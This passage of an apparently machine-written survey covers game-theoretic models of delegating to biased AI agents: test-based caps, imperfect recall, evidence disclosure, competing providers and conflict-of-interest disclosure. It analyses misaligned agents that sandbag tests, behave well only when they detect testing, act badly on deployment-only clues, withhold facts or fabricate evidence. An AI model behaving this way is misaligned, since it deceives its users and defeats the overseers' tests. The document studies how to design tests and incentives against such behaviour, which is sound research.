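With b = 0.1, for example, an uninformed agent would choose 0.6. If the user forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.8, that agent must choose 0.4 or 0.8 instead, which raises its expected loss by 0.04. If it chooses 0.4, the user does no worse than at 0.6, because both are 0.1 away from her own best guess. The gap therefore makes being uninformed worse for the agent without hurting the user, though it does hurt her when the agent learns that an amount near the middle is best. If the agent had no bias, a gap of the same size around 1/2 would hurt her as much as the agent. This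 is why Ball and Gao find that, for some costs of research, a user does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one.

### Letting test results set the limits

A user who doesn't know the agent's bias might test the agent first and set the cap according to its score. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies when this works. In the paper's model, an agent can deliberately score below its ability, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot score above its ability.

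Suppose half of all agents are weak, meaning they can carry out amounts only up to 0.9, and have a bias of 0.1. The other half are capable of carrying out any amount and have a bias of 0.4. A user who could tell them apart would cap the weak agents at 0.9 and the capable ones at 0.6, and would lose about 0.042 on average. But if she sets the caps by test score, a capable agent will fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap. She then loses about 0.102 with that agent, more than she would lose with no agent.

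Bergemann and colleagues prove that if more capable agents are also more biased, no rule that bases the cap on a test beats giving every agent the same cap. In the example, that cap is about 0.71, and the user's average loss is 0.047. If more capable agents are less biased, the test is as good for the user as knowing each agent's bias. Capable agents have no reason to fail, because passing gets them the higher cap, and weak agents cannot pass.

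### Tests the agent cannot recognize

A misaligned agent can also pass a test by behaving well until the test is over. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) illustrates the danger with Volkswagen diesel cars, some of which contained software that detected emissions tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines what a user can learn if the agent cannot tell a test from a real task.

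Suppose 60 per cent of agents are misaligned. The user gets 1 if she uses an agent that acts well and −1 if she uses one that acts badly. An aligned agent always acts well. A misaligned agent gets 1 from acting badly in the real task and −1 from acting well, and any agent she rejects gets 0. Using an untested agent gives her 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so she would rather use none. If she could recognize the aligned agents and use only those, she would get 0.4 on average.

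A misaligned agent that recognizes tests passes all of them and then acts badly, so testing is worthless. Now suppose every task looks the same to it and it remembers none of the earlier ones. It can then only settle on some probability p of acting well, which applies to tests and the real task alike. If the user accepts only agents that act well in all N tests, its expected payoff is

pᴺ × (1 − 2p)

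A high p helps the agent pass the tests, but it gains from the real task only by acting badly there. Its best choice is p = N/(2N + 2).

| Number of tests | Chance a misaligned agent acts well in each task | Chance it passes every test | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.325 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 5.3% | 0.392 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 0.399 |

With more tests, a misaligned agent behaves better in each one but has more chances to reveal its misalignment. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always stronger, so with enough tests the user rejects almost every misaligned agent.

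If being used is worth more to the misaligned agent, the user may want to accept it. Suppose it gets 3 from acting badly and still −1 from acting well. It would then rather act well up to three quarters of the time than be rejected. A user who promises to accept any agent that acts well in nearly three quarters of a long series of tests gets about 0.5 from each misaligned agent and 0.7 on average, compared with 0.4 from rejecting every misaligned agent. But she has to be able to commit to this rule. If she would accept a misaligned agent however it acted, it would have no reason to act well, so without commitment she can't get more than 0.4.

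The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent doesn't remember earlier tests. A developer can ensure this by resetting the agent or running fresh copies. Making a test look exactly like real use is harder, but Chen and colleagues show that the agent can see some clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue it could see in real use also appears regularly in tests. The agent must then sometimes act badly after seeing one of those clues, because otherwise it would gain nothing from being used, and a long enough series of tests will catch it.

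This method fails if a clue appears only in real use. Suppose nine out of ten real tasks contain such a clue, for example a live payment account. In the first version of the example, a misaligned agent does best to act badly when it sees the clue and well otherwise. It then passes every test, and a user who relies on the results gets 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.08, however many tests she runs. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. The method can work when clues are imperfect, so this finding alone does not rule it out, but it makes it doubtful that developers have removed every clue that appears only in real use.

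The user can also vary the number of tests at random, so that even an agent that remembers every test can't tell whether the next task is real. If she can commit to this plan, it works about as well as erasing the agent's memory. But the plan sometimes requires her to put an agent to work after little or no testing, and she would then want to back out. If she can't commit, the tests achieve nothing. A misaligned agent knows that the last possible round must be real, so it acts badly then. Its good behaviour before that round therefore gives her no reason to trust it, and Chen and colleagues show that the same argument extends back to every earlier round.

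### Evidence the agent cannot fake

Advice from a biased agent loses much of its value because the agent can say anything. If the user can check whatever the agent shows her, it can withhold facts but not misstate them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman in this position, who earns more when the buyer buys more.

Suppose the product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. If the agent shows nothing and the user infers nothing from its silence, she expects a quality of 3 on average. An agent whose product is a 4 or 5 will therefore show proof of its quality. Once the user realizes this, she takes silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an agent with a 3 will also show proof. Silence then means a 1 or 2, which gives an agent with a 2 a reason to do the same. Only an agent with the worst product stays silent, so the user knows the quality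 in every case. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman reached the same result independently in 1981, according to the lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025).

The agent reveals everything even though its interests differ from the user's, so she gets her full-information payoff. But this requires her to know that the agent has the facts and that showing them costs it nothing. Suppose the agent has no data half the time, so its silence may not mean it is hiding something. If agents hide qualities 1 and 2, products with no report have an average quality of about 2.6. An agent with a 2 then does better to stay silent and one with a 3 does better to speak, so disclosure stops at 3. *Disclosure models* explains that a cost of disclosure has a similar effect, because an agent with a fairly good product may prefer to save the cost.

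The user must also notice when something is missing. In the product example with two features, the agent could mention only one, so the user could infer little from its silence about the other. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, but an AI agent that has read a thousand pages and reports on three gives the user no easy way to do so. The agent may also make up evidence, as a question-answering model learned to do in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, so the user has to open the documents it cites.

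Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusion when someone withholds information. In each of 45 rounds, one participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another, who then guessed it. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the informed participant earned more for a higher one. About 95 per cent of those with a 4 or 5 showed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 paid better than showing it, because guessers overestimated hidden numbers.

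Experience in both roles did not solve the problem. Behaviour reached the predicted outcome only when participants learned the true number after every round. Showing them overall figures late in the session on how often people disclosed each number was not enough. A user who never finds out what her agent left out lacks the same feedback as the participants who did not improve.

How much a user is harmed by reading nothing into silence depends on the kind of evidence the agent gives. If the agent either proves the whole state or stays silent, she is still at least as well off as with no agent, because she makes the best choice after proof and acts as she would have anyway after silence. With partial evidence she can end up worse off, which is why a user who took the single mentioned feature at face value could lose money on true statements. Evidence can also hurt her if someone else sees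 it, as in the game where her opponent treated silence as proof of weakness.

### Consulting several agents

If one agent hides something, a rival may reveal it. Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a user who hears in turn from two biased experts, both of whom know the relevant facts. They found that consulting both is always worthwhile if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

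Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a more general condition. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of AI provider i. The condition is that some weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In other words, a weighted average of the providers' goals must come within ε of the user's goal, even if no provider's own goal does. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each of which wants good treatment but also favours one company's drugs. Each drug has only one maker, so the biases cancel out in the average.

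The two-state example shows why this helps. Suppose two providers know the state, and each gets whatever the user gets. One provider also gets a bonus of 5 when she takes action 1, and the other gets the same bonus when she takes action 2. Exactly one of them receives the bonus each time, so their payoffs add up to twice hers plus 5. If she gets less than her full-information payoff of 3, revealing the state would raise this total, so at least one provider would gain by revealing it. She therefore gets 3 in every equilibrium.

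The general proof follows the same steps. When the average matches the user's goal only approximately, she may lose up to 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned agent. The proof also needs the outcome to be the same whichever provider decides to help her. This holds if an aligned agent could lead her to her best action, since she would take that action no matter who told her. Collina and colleagues show that this requirement is unnecessary if she tries out all the providers and then uses only the best one.

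If both providers favoured action 1, no average of their goals would match the user's. Each could recommend action 1 in state 1 and half the time in state 2, which is just rare enough that she would still follow the recommendation. She would get 2, the same as with no agent, and neither provider would gain by telling her more. The number of agents therefore matters less than whether their biases differ. Providers that train their models on the same kind of user ratings may share a bias that averaging their goals would not remove.

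Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition holds by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood for the user, and under 100 rephrasings of it, which stood for imperfectly aligned agents. A weighted mixture of the rephrased versions matched the user much better than the best single version did. Mixtures of language models' answers also came closer to real people's answers in opinion surveys. These tests concern only the condition on preferences, but the guarantee also assumes that each provider commits to rules for how its model will respond, and that the user knows these rules and makes the best use of them.

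A second source can make things worse if it adds its own distortions. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026), sources can lie, but they lose more from larger lies. Such losses can protect a user who has only one source. For example, a product's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The agent gains 0.4 from a sale and loses x if it overstates the value by x, so it never exaggerates by more than 0.4. If she buys whenever it claims at least 0.2, she buys some products worth as little as −0.2. If she insists on a claim of at least 0.4, the agent will claim that much only for products worth at least 0, and she makes no mistakes.

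A user this sceptical gains nothing from a second source with the opposite bias, and Sanesi and Vaccari show that it can leave her worse off. Less sceptical users can gain a lot. In the equilibria that Sanesi and Vaccari consider most plausible, adding the second source helps if that source is as constrained as the first or faces serious enough consequences for lying. A rival agent that faces no consequences for false claims may only add noise.

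Competition also gives the user more agents to check. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a user whose own agent compares offers from competing platforms. If nobody keeps track of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims its offer is perfect, and the user in effect picks at random. Her agent can correct for a platform's exaggeration, but only after she has tried something from that platform.

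Suppose her original platform always gives her 0.5. She switches to a market of 20 platforms that all claim to offer 1, but one would give her 1 and 18 would give her nothing. Even if her agent corrects each record fully after a single purchase, her average payoff over the first ten purchases is at most 0.15, because the platforms she hasn't tried still look perfect and keep attracting her. The number of purchases needed to guarantee a gain grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In a simulation based on Amazon data, keeping records helped, but the average user still did worse than on her original platform.

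### Disclosing the agent's interests

A regulator could also require each agent to disclose who pays it. This is meant to help a user who doesn't know the agent's reporting rule. If she learns that the agent adds 0.1 to every report, she can subtract 0.1. Accuracy labels on AI systems work on the same principle, and they helped people choose better systems. But disclosing an adviser's interests may change the advice, whereas labeling a system doesn't change its accuracy.

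Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave the person being advised worse off, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine it closely. The participants earned more for accurate estimates, but some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When this conflict was disclosed, participants discounted the advice, but the advisers exaggerated more, and the discount was too small to make up for it. These participants earned less than those whose equally conflicted advisers had disclosed nothing. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers expected the discount and tried to offset it, and also felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

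In the Crawford–Sobel model, a user who takes a report of θ + 0.1 at face value loses 0.01. If disclosure leads her to subtract 0.05 and the agent to add another 0.1, her choice is 0.15 too high and she loses 0.0225.

In later experiments, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither helped nor hurt. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, since refusing would suggest that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private, so someone using an AI agent alone may feel little of it.

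Whether an AI agent would exaggerate more after disclosure probably depends on its training. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested reported the true state plus their bias, but the learning algorithm that Calvano and colleagues studied began to exaggerate again whenever the user adjusted to it. A company that keeps training its model to increase sales might unintentionally cause the same escalation.

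Disclosure can also protect users by changing how the adviser behaves. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. If a company gave up a commission rather than publish it, even users who never read disclosures would benefit.
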